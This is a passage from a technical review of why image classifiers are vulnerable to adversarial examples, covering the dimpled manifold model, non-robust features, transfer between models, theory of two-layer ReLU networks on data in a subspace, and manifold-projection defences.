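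This argument has a gap, because the training loss depends only on g, whatever λ is. A large λ flattens the boundary, but g still has to change just as much between neighbouring clusters. In a real network the same hidden units determine both g and λ, so learning one can affect the other, but then the explanation has to come from how the network learns. In the cube, for instance, z is 0.5 for every training example, so the weights on z work like extra bias terms and training changes them along with the biases. Melamed and others later analysed two-layer networks in which training cannot change the normal components.

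### Evidence for two phases

Shamir and colleagues could observe the boundary directly in low dimensions. They trained a two-layer network with 4,000 hidden units on data lying on a line in a plane and on a sheet in a cube. In both cases, the boundary moved close to the data within the first few epochs (passes through the training set) and developed dimples later.

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, too many to plot the decision boundary, so the researchers trained a ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and measured the average distance from the test images to its boundary during training. The distance fell quickly for a few epochs, then fluctuated without falling further.

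This is weak evidence for two phases. The distance was already small before training. The distance is roughly the gap between the two highest scores divided by the length of that gap's gradient, so it falls whenever the network's sensitivity to its input grows faster than the gap. A tilted boundary could produce the same curve. The flat part of the curve doesn't show that dimples were forming, and an average distance can't show whether the boundary runs parallel to the manifold.

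The decision boundary does not always move close to the data early in training. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, trained a network to distinguish black images from white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. After one epoch the network was robust. After 20 epochs it had fitted 99.9% of the training labels, and changing each pixel by 0.01 was enough to flip almost any test image, although a robust classifier for this problem can withstand changes of 0.9. The boundary moved close to the data late, as the network fitted the wrong labels, much as in Tanay and Griffin's hard-margin experiment. Because these images form two tight clusters rather than a sheet with alternating labels, the experiment doesn't refute the dimpled manifold model for photographs.

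### How far off the manifold the perturbations point

To measure directions on real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the data manifold with autoencoders. An autoencoder's encoder compresses an image to k numbers, and its decoder turns k numbers back into an image. The researchers slightly changed each of an image's k numbers in turn, decoded the result, and recorded how the picture changed. They used the flat subspace spanned by these k changes as the set of tangent directions.

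The table gives their main results, all for L2 attacks. The effect of a perturbation is how much it raises the target class's score relative to the original class's.

| Measurement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder's k | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Length of perturbation ÷ length of its on-manifold part | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| The same ratio for a random vector | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
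| Share of the effect due to the on-manifold part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Average distance, unrestricted attack | 1.01 | 0.3 | 0.149 |
| Average distance, off-manifold attack | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Average distance, on-manifold attack | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |

As with the circles and the letters, perturbations show a preference for normal directions only if their ratio exceeds that of a random vector, which is about √(d/k). Shamir and colleagues state this baseline themselves. Only CIFAR-10 exceeds it, and only slightly. Its ratio of 5.59 corresponds to an angle of about 80° from the manifold, compared with 78° for a random vector. On MNIST and ImageNet, adversarial perturbations point off the manifold less than random vectors do. They suggest that MNIST is different because even a linear classifier does well on it, but they don't explain the ImageNet result.

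The effect shares also need a baseline. If a network is nearly linear around an image and the attack follows its gradient, the on-manifold part's share of the effect equals its share of the perturbation's squared length. For a randomly oriented gradient, this share averages k/d, which is 2.0% for MNIST, 4.2% for CIFAR-10 and 2.4% for ImageNet. The measured shares for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are about the same. Shamir and colleagues correctly conclude that the networks rely mainly on off-manifold perturbations, but a randomly oriented gradient would give the same result.

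The distances follow the same pattern. By Fawzi and colleagues' result, the baseline for an attacker confined to k random directions is again √(d/k). The on-manifold attacks went 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7 times as far as the unrestricted ones, against baselines of 7, 4.9 and 6.5. CIFAR-10, at 6.2, is again the only dataset above its baseline. That figure is rough because, according to the listed settings, the on-manifold attack moved in steps of length 1.2 and stopped at the first wrong label, so it could easily overshoot when the average distance was only 1.87.

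These measurements show that attackers hardly need the on-manifold directions, since excluding them lengthened the perturbations by only a few per cent. That fits the codimension argument, because there are so many more normal directions. But the dimpled model makes the stronger claim that training favours the normal directions, and the only support for this is a small excess on one of three datasets.

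### The autoencoder as a manifold

The approximation of the manifold is also poor relative to the size of the perturbations. The average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.76 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 distance is 26 times the length of a typical adversarial perturbation, and the ImageNet distance is 260 times. Shamir and colleagues also list mean squared errors, which imply distances 10 to 14 times smaller, so one set of figures must be wrong. Even the smaller distances are longer than the perturbations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

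They calculated the tangent directions at the reconstruction but applied them at the original image. This error in position would not matter if the manifold were flat, but on a curved manifold the directions at two points that far apart could differ considerably.

The more basic problem is that natural images differ in fine texture, but an autoencoder with a small k discards much of it, so the experiment counts texture as off-manifold. "Off-manifold" in these measurements therefore includes many directions in which images vary only a little, as well as any in which they don't vary at all. The autoencoder for CIFAR-10 also learned only planes and cars, and the one for ImageNet learned only goldfish and white sharks. On the other hand, 128 and 3,584 are far above the usual estimates of k, so some directions counted as on-manifold may actually be normal to the manifold.

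The pictures are more persuasive than the ratios. The on-manifold part of a perturbation opened the loops of an 8 to make it look like a 2, and turned a plane's runway blue like the sea. The off-manifold part looked like noise around the object. Some of this contrast comes from the method, because an autoencoder's decoder can only make the kinds of changes it learned from natural images.

### Predictive features

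Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose the best-known rival explanation. They hold that adversarial perturbations change patterns that really do help to predict the label, but that people can't see. A feature, in their definition, is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1,

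f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero

f is robustly useful if the average of [min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)] is above zero

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards a network for relying on any useful feature, robust or not.

Their theoretical model has two classes with normal distributions, centred on +μ and −μ. If the directions vary independently, the most accurate classifier gives each one a weight of μᵢ/σᵢ², its mean divided by its variance. Suppose the mean and standard deviation are both 1 in one direction and both 0.01 in another. The two directions are equally informative, but their weights are 1 and 100. Using both instead of only the first raises accuracy from 84% to 92%, while the average distance to the boundary falls from 1 to 0.02. The boundary has tilted along a low-variance direction and accuracy has improved, so the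 resulting adversarial examples would be type 1 in Tanay and Griffin's taxonomy.

Shamir and colleagues call the two accounts complementary and associate non-robust features with the off-manifold directions. This can't be right if the manifold is flat, because directions in which the data never vary can't help predict the label. The two accounts are compatible only if the manifold has some thickness, or curves enough that a normal direction at one image is a tangent direction at another.

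Nakkiran objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is nearly empty, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart with the same values on all natural data. Adding λ(n·x − b) to a robust feature, with a large λ, gives such a counterpart. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such hybrids, but argue that their main experiment rules them out as the explanation.

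### The relabelling experiment

For that experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each CIFAR-10 training image and perturbed the image until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the perturbed image as the target class. To a person, almost all of the new training set looks mislabelled. They trained a network from scratch on this set and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

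With targets chosen at random, the new network got 63.3% of the test images right. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. In a harder version, a fixed rule set the target, so all dogs, for example, received the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible content would get almost every test image wrong, but the new network scored 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with the fixed rule. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule.

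Shamir and colleagues interpret the result geometrically, for two classes. Suppose that the first network's boundary passes ε below each cat and ε above each guacamole. The attack moves the cats down by 2ε and the guacamoles up by 2ε, which warps the sheet. According to the dimpled model, the second network's boundary first clings to the warped sheet and then bends back by ε to put each moved image on the side of its new label. The boundary ends up at −2ε + ε = −ε relative to a cat's original position, which is where the first network's boundary was. An unaltered cat lies above it, so the second network labels it correctly.

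This works only if the boundary bends back by less than 2ε, and it is hard to see why it should. The original flat sheet is a simpler boundary, and it fits the new training set perfectly, because all the images labelled "cat" are now above it and all those labelled "guacamole" are below it. But every unaltered image lies exactly on the sheet, so the network could do no better than chance on those images. In the formula, the new labels favour a lower g at the cats and a higher g at the guacamoles, the opposite of what the clean test images require. The geometric reading therefore requires the boundary to follow the warp before it responds to the labels. Shamir and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram but don't test it.

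Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, make the same point about hybrid features. An attack would change only the useless part of a hybrid, so a new network would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong label and fail on clean images, but it didn't fail. Eric Wallace had suggested that the second network simply copies the first, which is called distillation. They reply that the experiment works even when the two networks have different architectures, so the second network can't be copying the weights. If it copies the features, they argue, those features must be good, or it would not do well on the test images.

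### Perturbations that teach nothing

Two years before the dimpled manifold model appeared, Nakkiran in effect tested the geometric reading by trying to attack a network while moving the image only off the manifold. Each step of the attack lowered the attacked network's loss for the target class and the average loss for the true class on ten other networks trained on the same data. The resulting images fooled the attacked network about 99% of the time.

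A new network learned nothing useful from the new perturbations. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule and an L∞ limit of 8/255, a network trained on ordinary perturbations reached 23.7% accuracy on clean test images, and one trained on the new perturbations reached 2.5%. The second network gave 75.9% of the test images the wrong label that the rule assigned to their class, so it had learned from the visible content. Crawford and colleagues confirmed this, with accuracies of 11.3% for random targets and 7.8% for the fixed rule.

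Nakkiran didn't measure the manifold, so these perturbations may not be normal to it. The attack avoids whatever affects the other ten networks, which would include any normal directions in which all the networks have steep slopes. If the perturbations are normal to the manifold, the result counts heavily against the geometric reading, which predicts that the second network can learn from normal perturbations alone.

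Ordinary attacks produce both kinds of perturbation. Crawford and colleagues attacked one network and measured how much each perturbation changed the average output of four others, trained separately. At a limit of 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks changed that average by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. They call these perturbations adversarial bugs. At 8/255, the usual limit, the share was 0.2%. So very small perturbations often exploit quirks of a single network, but almost all perturbations at the usual limit affect something the networks share.

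*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues showed non-robust features to be useful in only one setting, supervised classification, where a network learns from labelled images. This weakens the case for calling them properties of the images in general, but it matters less for explaining adversarial examples, which are a problem in that same setting.

### Transfer between models

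Shamir and colleagues name transfer as the main problem the dimpled model leaves open, and hope that the shared shape of the data manifold will help solve it. But a shared manifold is not enough to explain transfer. In the cube, one network could have its "cat" region above the sheet and another could have it below. Both boundaries would be close to the sheet, but an attack that fooled one network would make the other more confident. The problem is worse with 3,052 normal directions, because two directions chosen at random are almost perpendicular, and a perturbation along one network's steepest slope would barely affect another.

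*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on an internet forum, raises a similar difficulty. Different networks would be unlikely to share adversarial examples if these came from arbitrary quirks in how each network behaves on inputs that training did not cover.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks share adversarial examples because they learn the same non-robust features from the data. To test this, they trained five architectures on the relabelled images they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. Five architectures are a small sample, but Nakkiran's attack adds a useful extreme case. It was designed not to fool other networks, and its adversarial examples transferred to a new network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary L∞ attacks. Engstrom and colleagues added these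 images to their plot and found that they fitted the trend. Networks learn little from perturbations that rarely transfer, as one would expect if transfer depends on predictive features.

In 2023, Chen and Liu, in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, gave a theory of transfer that relies on the manifold instead. They model a two-class network as a product:

f(x) = s(x) × (r − D(x)) / (r + D(x))

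Here D(x) is the distance from x to the data manifold, and s(x) is positive or negative depending on which class's learned region is closer. On the manifold the second factor is 1. At distances greater than r it is negative, so the label flips. Chen and Liu prove that if two networks share this factor, all of one network's adversarial examples for an image transfer to the other, as long as the image is in a region that the first network has learned, even with the wrong label. This would explain why attackers can succeed with a quite inaccurate copy of the target network.

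They also prove that every image has an off-manifold adversarial example if a tube of radius r around the manifold does not intersect itself. Where the manifold curves more tightly, some images may have no such example, and they suggest this as a reason why transfer attacks often fail.

The theory assumes much of what it is meant to explain, because two networks with the same factor already have the same flipping surface. The factor also depends only on distance from the manifold, not on direction. Random noise slightly longer than r would therefore flip the label as reliably as an aimed perturbation, but real networks tolerate random noise many times longer than r. Chen and Liu prove a weaker result for networks built from ReLUs, the units that make most image networks piecewise linear. In that case, an adversarial example for one network limits the other network's confidence in the original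 label but does not necessarily change its answer.

### What adversarial training changes

Shamir and colleagues argue that adversarial training deepens the dimples. It adds perturbed copies of each training image about 2ε away in a normal direction, and the boundary has to bend that much further to get around them. Sharper bends are harder to learn and may miss small clusters, which would explain the loss of accuracy on clean images. The path to the boundary off the manifold also becomes longer, while the path along the manifold stays about the same length, so the gradient turns towards the manifold and the perturbations begin to look like the target class.

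Kim, Seo and Jeon conjecture in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* that adversarial training removes tilt along low-variance directions. Close to the manifold, removing tilt and deepening the dimples are the same change. In the formula for the cube, a smaller λ increases the dimples' depth, |g|/λ, and makes the boundary cross the sheet at a steeper angle. The two accounts differ farther from the manifold. If training only deepens the dimples, a somewhat longer step in the same normal direction should still fool the network, as Shamir and colleagues expect. But if training removes the tilt entirely, the boundary is perpendicular to the sheet, so no step in a normal direction will reach it.

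Neither paper tests this on an image network. Kim and colleagues used an image generator to approximate the manifold, and found that adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks were closer to it than those for ordinary networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Stronger training attacks brought them even closer. Both accounts predict these results. Each paper illustrates the boundary itself only with a toy example that suits its own account. Kim and colleagues used two separate clouds of points in a plane, which an untilted line can divide, and Shamir and colleagues used the sheet in the cube, where the boundary has to bend.

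Ilyas and colleagues proved something close to Kim's conjecture for their model with normal distributions. Adversarial training replaces each direction's variance σ² with

σ²/2 + c + √(cσ² + σ⁴/4)

where c is larger for stronger attacks. In the earlier example, with c = 0.1, the variance of the second direction rises from 0.0001 to about 0.1, and its weight falls from 100 to about 0.1. The average distance to the boundary returns to about 1, but accuracy falls back to 84%, because the direction that made the classifier vulnerable was also informative.

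On CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues measured the size of the L2 perturbation needed to change the features that separately trained networks share. The average was 0.38 for ordinary networks and 1.61 for adversarially trained ones. They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to tolerate small changes to its weights. It cut the share of adversarial bugs at 3/255 from about 40% to 16%, but the average perturbation needed to change shared features stayed at 0.38.

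## Two-layer networks trained on data in a linear subspace

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that steep slopes off the data manifold in these networks come from the random starting weights, not from training. When the data lie in a linear subspace, training can't change the weights in directions perpendicular to it, so the random starting values remain in those directions.

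### Weights that training cannot change

The network has one hidden layer of m units. Unit i takes the dot product of the input x with its own weight vector wᵢ, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's score is a weighted sum of these outputs, and its sign gives the class:

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x)

Each of the d coordinates of wᵢ starts as a random number with variance 1/d, a standard choice that gives wᵢ a length of about 1. Each uᵢ is set randomly to +1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed. Training adjusts only the wᵢ, using gradient descent on the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yN(x))), where the label y is +1 or −1. The data lie in a k-dimensional subspace through the origin. The proof assumes nothing else about the data, so there can be any number of training examples in any arrangement.

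For a single example, the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is

(slope of the loss) × y × uᵢ × [1 if wᵢ·x > 0, otherwise 0] × x

Everything before the final x is a number, so each training step changes wᵢ by a multiple of x, or by a sum of such multiples if the step uses several examples. The inputs have no normal component, so these changes have none either. The normal part of wᵢ, written ŵᵢ, therefore keeps its initial value throughout training.

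Support vector machines have no random initialization, so they have no leftover initial weights in directions where the data has zero variance. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) had already derived the same effect of initialization for linear regression. When gradient descent fits a linear function to data in a linear subspace, the function's slope in any direction normal to the subspace stays at its initial value.

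### How steep the leftover slope is

At a data point x, the gradient of the score is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the active units, those with wᵢ·x > 0. Its normal part is the same sum with ŵᵢ in place of wᵢ. Each uᵢ² is 1/m. Each ŵᵢ has d − k random coordinates of variance 1/d, so its squared length averages (d − k)/d.

The normal parts have no influence on training, or on which units are active at a data point, because the data have no normal component to multiply them by. They are therefore still independent random vectors after training, and their average squared lengths simply add up. If a of the m units are active, the squared length of the normal gradient averages

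(a/m) × (d − k)/d

With half the units active, d = 3,072 and k = 20, the average squared length of the normal gradient is 0.497, so its length is about 0.7. Melamed and colleagues prove that the squared length is at least half its average, except with probability e^(−(d−k)/16), which is negligible here.

The normal gradient's length of 0.7 combines slopes of only about 0.013 in each of 3,052 normal directions, but it does not grow without limit as codimension increases. The formula depends on the share of directions that are normal, not on their number. With k = 20, raising d from 40 to 3,072 increases the length from 0.5 to 0.7, and raising d further cannot take it past 0.71. The length stays bounded because the standard starting weights get smaller as d grows, which cancels the effect of having more directions.

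Whether 0.7 is steep depends on the size of the data and of the scores. Melamed and colleagues consider inputs whose coordinates are around 1, so an input has length about √d, or 55 in this example. Suppose the network gives an input a score of 5, where the logistic loss is below 0.01. If the score fell linearly, a normal perturbation of length 5/0.7, or about 7, would bring it to zero. That is 13% of the input's length, and the perturbation moves the input away from all the data, including the other class.

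They also argue that scores can't grow much, because the slope of the logistic loss falls exponentially as the score rises. If the number of training steps is polynomial in d, training effectively stops by the time the lowest score on a training example reaches about (log d)². For very large d, this is far below √d. But at d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, (log d)² is about 64 and √d is about 55, so the argument does not guarantee a small perturbation. The perturbation is small at that size only if training stops at lower scores, as it did in their toy experiments, which ended once every training example had a score of 0.1 or 0.3 on the correct side.

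### From a slope to an adversarial example

The straight-line estimate ignores units that switch on or off during the step. A step normal to the subspace changes wᵢ·x for every unit, so units that would lower the score may switch off, and others that raise it may switch on.

To rule this out, Melamed and colleagues move the input in a direction other than the gradient. For an input with a positive score, this direction is the sum of the ŵᵢ of all units with a negative uᵢ, active or not, minus the sum of the ŵᵢ of all units with a positive uᵢ. Moving this way increases the input to every negative unit and never increases the input to a positive one. The positive units therefore can't raise the score, and the active negative units steadily lower it.

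The method works only if each ŵᵢ overlaps with itself more than with the rest of the sum. Its overlap with itself is about (d − k)/d, and its overlap with the other units' normal parts is around √(m(d − k))/d, so there have to be more normal directions than hidden units. The theorem requires

d − k ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d)

It then guarantees, with probability at least 1 − 5(m e^(−(d−k)/16) + 1/√d), that a normal perturbation flips the label and has a length of at most

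8√2 × |N(x)| × (m/a′) × √(d/(d − k))

where a′ is the number of active units that push against the current label.

These conditions are so restrictive that for d = 3,072 and k = 20, the network can have at most 8 hidden units. If two of the eight count towards a′, the guaranteed length is about 45 times the score, or 32 times the straight-line estimate. Melamed and colleagues call the width limit a limitation of their proof technique. The theorem shows that such perturbations exist and how their length scales, but it is too loose to estimate how vulnerable a network of realistic size would be.

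### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If the vulnerability comes from leftover starting weights, smaller starting weights should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues prove that when the starting weights have standard deviation β, the normal gradient almost certainly has length at most β√(2a(d − k)/m). Setting β to 1/(√2 × d) keeps this length below 1/√d. Canceling a score of 1 then takes a perturbation of length about √d, the same length as the input. For d = 3,072, this β is 78 times smaller than the standard one.

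Weight decay (L2 regularisation) gets there gradually. It adds (λ/2)‖wᵢ‖² to the loss for each unit, and so adds λwᵢ to the gradient. In the normal directions nothing else contributes to the gradient, so a step of size η gives

new ŵᵢ = ŵᵢ − ηλŵᵢ = (1 − ηλ)ŵᵢ

After T steps, the normal part has shrunk to (1 − ηλ)^T of its initial size, or roughly e^(−ηλT). In the tangent directions, the training loss counteracts this decay and keeps the useful weights from vanishing. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, the values from one of the paper's toy experiments, the normal part halves about every 6,900 steps. Shrinking it 78-fold would take around 44,000 steps.

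Another option is to add a normal component to the training inputs, so that the loss itself depends on the normal weights. He and colleagues analyse random noise of standard deviation σ in the normal directions. In linear regression on N examples, the fitted normal weight is then of order 1/(σ√N), so more noise or more data makes it smaller. In their experiments, ReLU networks needed far more data than linear ones for the same effect. The noise also reduces accuracy, and on a curved manifold it can move examples with different labels to the same place.

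The toy experiments of Melamed and colleagues used seven points on a line in the plane and 25 points on a plane in three dimensions. With default settings, the decision boundary passed close to the data points, just off the line or plane. Dividing the starting weights by three, or adding weight decay, moved the boundary much further away, and in one version left it almost perpendicular to the plane of the data. A five-layer network behaved the same way. Each problem had only one normal direction, and each layer had at least 100 units. These experiments are well outside the conditions of the theorem on perturbations, so the effect does not depend on those conditions.

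A more informative experiment varied only the scale of the first layer's starting weights in a three-layer network. One dataset was MNIST projected onto 32 principal components (k = 32, d = 784), and the other was random points on a sphere in 28 of 784 dimensions. In each dataset, 200 points were attacked in three ways: within the data's subspace, perpendicular to it, and without restriction. Smaller starting weights increased the perturbation needed for perpendicular and unrestricted attacks, but made almost no difference to attacks within the subspace. Since the unrestricted attacks also became harder, they must have relied heavily on leftover weights.

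### Vulnerability without any normal directions

Gradient training can produce a vulnerable network even when the data do not lie in a subspace. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) consider n training inputs of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to each other, with n smaller than d. Some two-layer network fits these data and resists perturbations of size proportional to √d, but gradient descent with very small steps converges to a network in which perturbations of order √(d/n) flip the predicted label of every training example.

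Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extend this to new test points and much larger training sets, for data in q well-separated clusters. The trained network classifies almost all new points correctly, but perturbations of order √(d/q) change their predicted class. The network responds to all q cluster directions at once, whereas a robust network could have a separate hidden unit for each cluster, so that it responds to only one cluster's direction near any input.

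Both results apply to networks of any width and any starting weights, provided training gets the loss low enough and then continues indefinitely. The adversarial direction is a sum of training inputs or cluster centres, each multiplied by its label, so it lies in directions that the data do occupy.

The direction in Vardi and colleagues' theorem depends only on the training data, so the same perturbation fools every two-layer network that gradient training might reach on those data. The direction that Melamed and colleagues construct also works for every input, but it depends on the network's random starting weights, so two networks with independent starts would have almost perpendicular directions. Although leftover weights can make a network vulnerable, they can't explain why different networks share adversarial examples.

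### Clusters shifted off the manifold

Haldar and colleagues extend the cluster result to low-dimensional data and define two kinds of attack by how a person would see them. An on-manifold attack moves an input within the data space, where the network's boundary roughly matches the human one, so an attack that fools the network tends to fool a person too. An off-manifold attack moves the input out of the data space, where the network's boundary is only an extrapolation, so the input can cross it while a person still sees the original class. In the proofs, the two kinds are perturbations parallel and perpendicular to a k-dimensional subspace.

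Their data form q clusters, each of which is k-dimensional apart from a little noise. They place the clusters in d dimensions without distorting distances, then shift each cluster as a whole by a random vector whose coordinates have variance τ². A two-layer network trained to convergence classifies new points correctly with high probability, however large the codimension. But there are off-manifold perturbations that fool it, with sizes of at most about

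L2: k / (cτ√(q(d − k)))

L∞: k√(log(2(d − k))) / (cτ(d − k))

up to constant factors, where c is the share of clusters belonging to the smaller class.

The proof requires τ² to shrink at least as fast as k/d, so that the shifts don't swamp the data. If τ were fixed instead, both sizes would go to zero as d − k grows. With τ² proportional to k/d, the L2 size becomes √(k/q)/c times √(d/(d − k)), and this second factor also appears in Melamed and colleagues' theorem. It is 1.41 when half the directions are normal and 1.003 when d = 3,072 and k = 20. Under L2, adding normal directions therefore has little further effect once they make up most of the space.

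The L∞ size goes to zero roughly as 1/√d. Much of this decrease comes from how L∞ measures size, because when a perturbation of fixed L2 length spreads evenly over more coordinates, the change in each one shrinks at that rate.

These bounds show that perturbations of a certain size succeed, but not that smaller ones fail, so a falling bound does not prove that robustness falls. To check, Haldar and colleagues ran simulations with k = 100 and increasing d, and measured the perturbation size that cut accuracy to 10%. This size followed the predicted trends. When they fixed d at 2,000 and increased k, the networks became more robust.

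"Off-manifold" has a slightly different meaning here than it had for Melamed and colleagues. The clusters have different shifts, so the training data do vary in the normal directions, and this variation helps to predict the label. The attack uses this variation by taking as its direction the sum of the clusters' normal shifts, each multiplied by its label. The labels therefore constrain the classifier in these directions, which are closer to the faint but predictive features described by Ilyas and colleagues.

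Haldar and colleagues accept that leftover starting weights matter when training is finite, but argue that they are not the main cause of off-manifold vulnerability because their effect disappears if training continues forever. The tangent parts of the weights keep growing while the normal parts stay fixed, so the normal parts eventually become negligible, but this takes far too long to help in practice. Under the logistic loss, scores grow roughly with the logarithm of training time, so raising a score from 5 to 10 takes around 150 times as many steps.

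In their simulations, starting weights 100 times smaller than usual made the networks only slightly more robust, and so did weight decay. This is compatible with the much larger benefits that Melamed and colleagues found. Both remedies remove leftover weights, but they don't target the normal weights that a network trained on shifted clusters also learns from the data.

### Padded and resized images

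Haldar and colleagues raised the codimension of real images by surrounding MNIST digits with a border of grey pixels. The border contains no information and leaves the distances between images unchanged, but the wider they made it, the smaller the perturbation needed to fool a small convolutional network. This held under both norms for MNIST and under L∞ for Fashion-MNIST.

The colour of the border may affect how vulnerable the network is. In a fully connected layer, the weight on a pixel that is always 0.5 receives half the gradient that the unit's bias receives, so training moves all the border weights together. An attacker can then exploit them all at once by brightening or darkening the border. Weights on a black border, where every pixel is zero, would stay at their random starting values. A convolutional network is more complicated, but a grey border probably adds some vulnerability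 that an always-zero dimension would not.

They also trained a network to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at three resolutions. Between 64 × 64 and 320 × 320 pixels, d rises from 12,288 to 307,200, while the estimated k stays around 30. Higher resolution made the network more vulnerable to L∞ attacks of the same size. Tanay and Griffin had found no such effect when they enlarged digits for a linear classifier, but their enlargement added no detail. Higher-resolution photographs contain fine textures that lower-resolution ones lack, and the network may have learned to rely on them, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of codimension.

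### Small variance instead of none

Real images vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so few weights keep exactly their initial values. Melamed and colleagues point out that 216 principal components contain 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10, which makes a flat subspace a fair approximation. The other 2,856 components contain the remaining 5%. Their average variance is about 1/250 of the average for the first 216, and training changes the weights along them slowly.

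Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, calculate how slowly gradient descent learns weights in low-variance directions. The loss curves most sharply in high-variance directions, which limits the step size that gradient descent can use without becoming unstable. That step size is far too small for low-variance directions, where the loss is nearly flat. Learning a weight there takes longer by a factor equal to the ratio of the variances, about 250 in the CIFAR-10 example. They prove this only for logistic regression and for two-layer networks without ReLUs.

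Whether longer training then helps depends on what the low-variance directions contain. If they are pure noise, the linear regression result of He and colleagues applies, and the fitted weight is of order 1/(σ√N). With σ = 0.01, the weight is about 10 for 100 examples and falls to about 1 only with 10,000. With 100 examples, training to the end would therefore make the function much steeper off the manifold than ordinary starting weights do, which is the tilt through overfitting that Tanay and Griffin described.

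If the low-variance directions help to predict the label, longer training should make the classifier more robust. Haldar and colleagues give the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but a few insects have longer wings than a hummingbird, and only the beak distinguishes these from birds. A classifier that has not fully learned to use the beak can label all its training examples correctly and still have its boundary very close to some of them.

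Their experiments seem to support this strongly, perhaps too strongly. They trained convolutional networks without adversarial examples for up to 1,000 epochs on MNIST and 4,000 on CIFAR-10. The loss was close to zero after about ten epochs, but measured robustness kept rising. On MNIST it rose faster with a second-order optimiser, which takes larger steps where the loss is flatter. The CIFAR-10 network reached about 60% accuracy under attack at 8/255, compared with 47% for an adversarially trained network that they cite.

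These figures come from projected gradient descent, which needs a usable gradient of the loss. After thousands of epochs, a network's scores can be so large that this gradient rounds to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Until someone repeats the test with attacks that don't have this weakness, the 60% is better read as a sign that the attack failed than that the network is robust. Even on these measurements, longer training did not help networks with batch normalisation, a common component of image classifiers that rescales a layer's inputs to a standard mean and spread.

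### Curved manifolds and deeper networks

On a curved manifold, a direction can be normal at one image and tangent at another, so training on the second image changes the weights in a direction that is normal at the first. The weights stay fixed only in directions perpendicular to every training input. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's circles lie in a single plane, so every added dimension is perpendicular to the data, and the weights left unchanged in those dimensions probably account for some of the vulnerability they found. No direction is likely to be perpendicular to every image in CIFAR-10. Melamed and colleagues posed the curved case as an open problem, and it still seems to be open.

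Depth is less of an obstacle. If the first layer is fully connected, the gradient for each of its weight vectors is still a multiple of the input, however many layers follow. When the data lies in a linear subspace, the weight vector's component normal to that subspace therefore stays fixed, as in a two-layer network. But the later layers also change during training, and the theorems here don't establish how much they amplify or dampen the effect of that component.

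Convolutional networks are a bigger problem for the theory. A 3-by-3 filter on a colour image has only 27 weights, and it trains on every patch of every image. Natural patches almost certainly vary at least a little in all 27 directions, so no part of the filter stays fixed during training. Convolutional networks can still have steep slopes off the manifold, but those slopes must arise in some other way.

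Results with weight decay suggest the same. If leftover starting weights were the main weakness of image networks, weight decay would remove most of that weakness, since nothing in the data counteracts the decay. But Galloway and colleagues found only a modest benefit on CIFAR-10.

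## Defences that remove off-manifold components

Weight decay gradually shrinks a network's slopes in directions in which the data do not vary. A more direct remedy is to remove the component of every input that is normal to the data manifold before the input reaches the classifier. This defence also tests the theory, because attacks that rely on normal directions should then fail.

Suppose a defence projects each input exactly onto the nearest point of the data manifold. A natural image perturbed by up to ε then ends up at most 2ε from the original, by the same reasoning as in Zhang and colleagues' bound. The classifier can be wrong only if it makes an on-manifold error within that distance, like those found on the spheres and the synthetic letters.

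An attack that ignores the projection shows whether ordinary adversarial perturbations lose their effect once the projection removes their component normal to the manifold. Attacking the projection and the classifier together is a much harder test, and it measures the robust accuracy of the whole system.

### Keeping the leading principal components

The simplest projection treats the manifold as flat. In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017), Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues kept the principal components along which the training images vary most, removed the rest, and retrained the classifier. Changing an image along any removed direction has no effect on the new classifier's output.

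They expected this to help because a linear classifier needs large weights to use low-variance components, and an attacker can exploit those weights. In a linear support vector machine trained on MNIST, many components with very low variance did have large weights, which is the tilt that Tanay and Griffin described.

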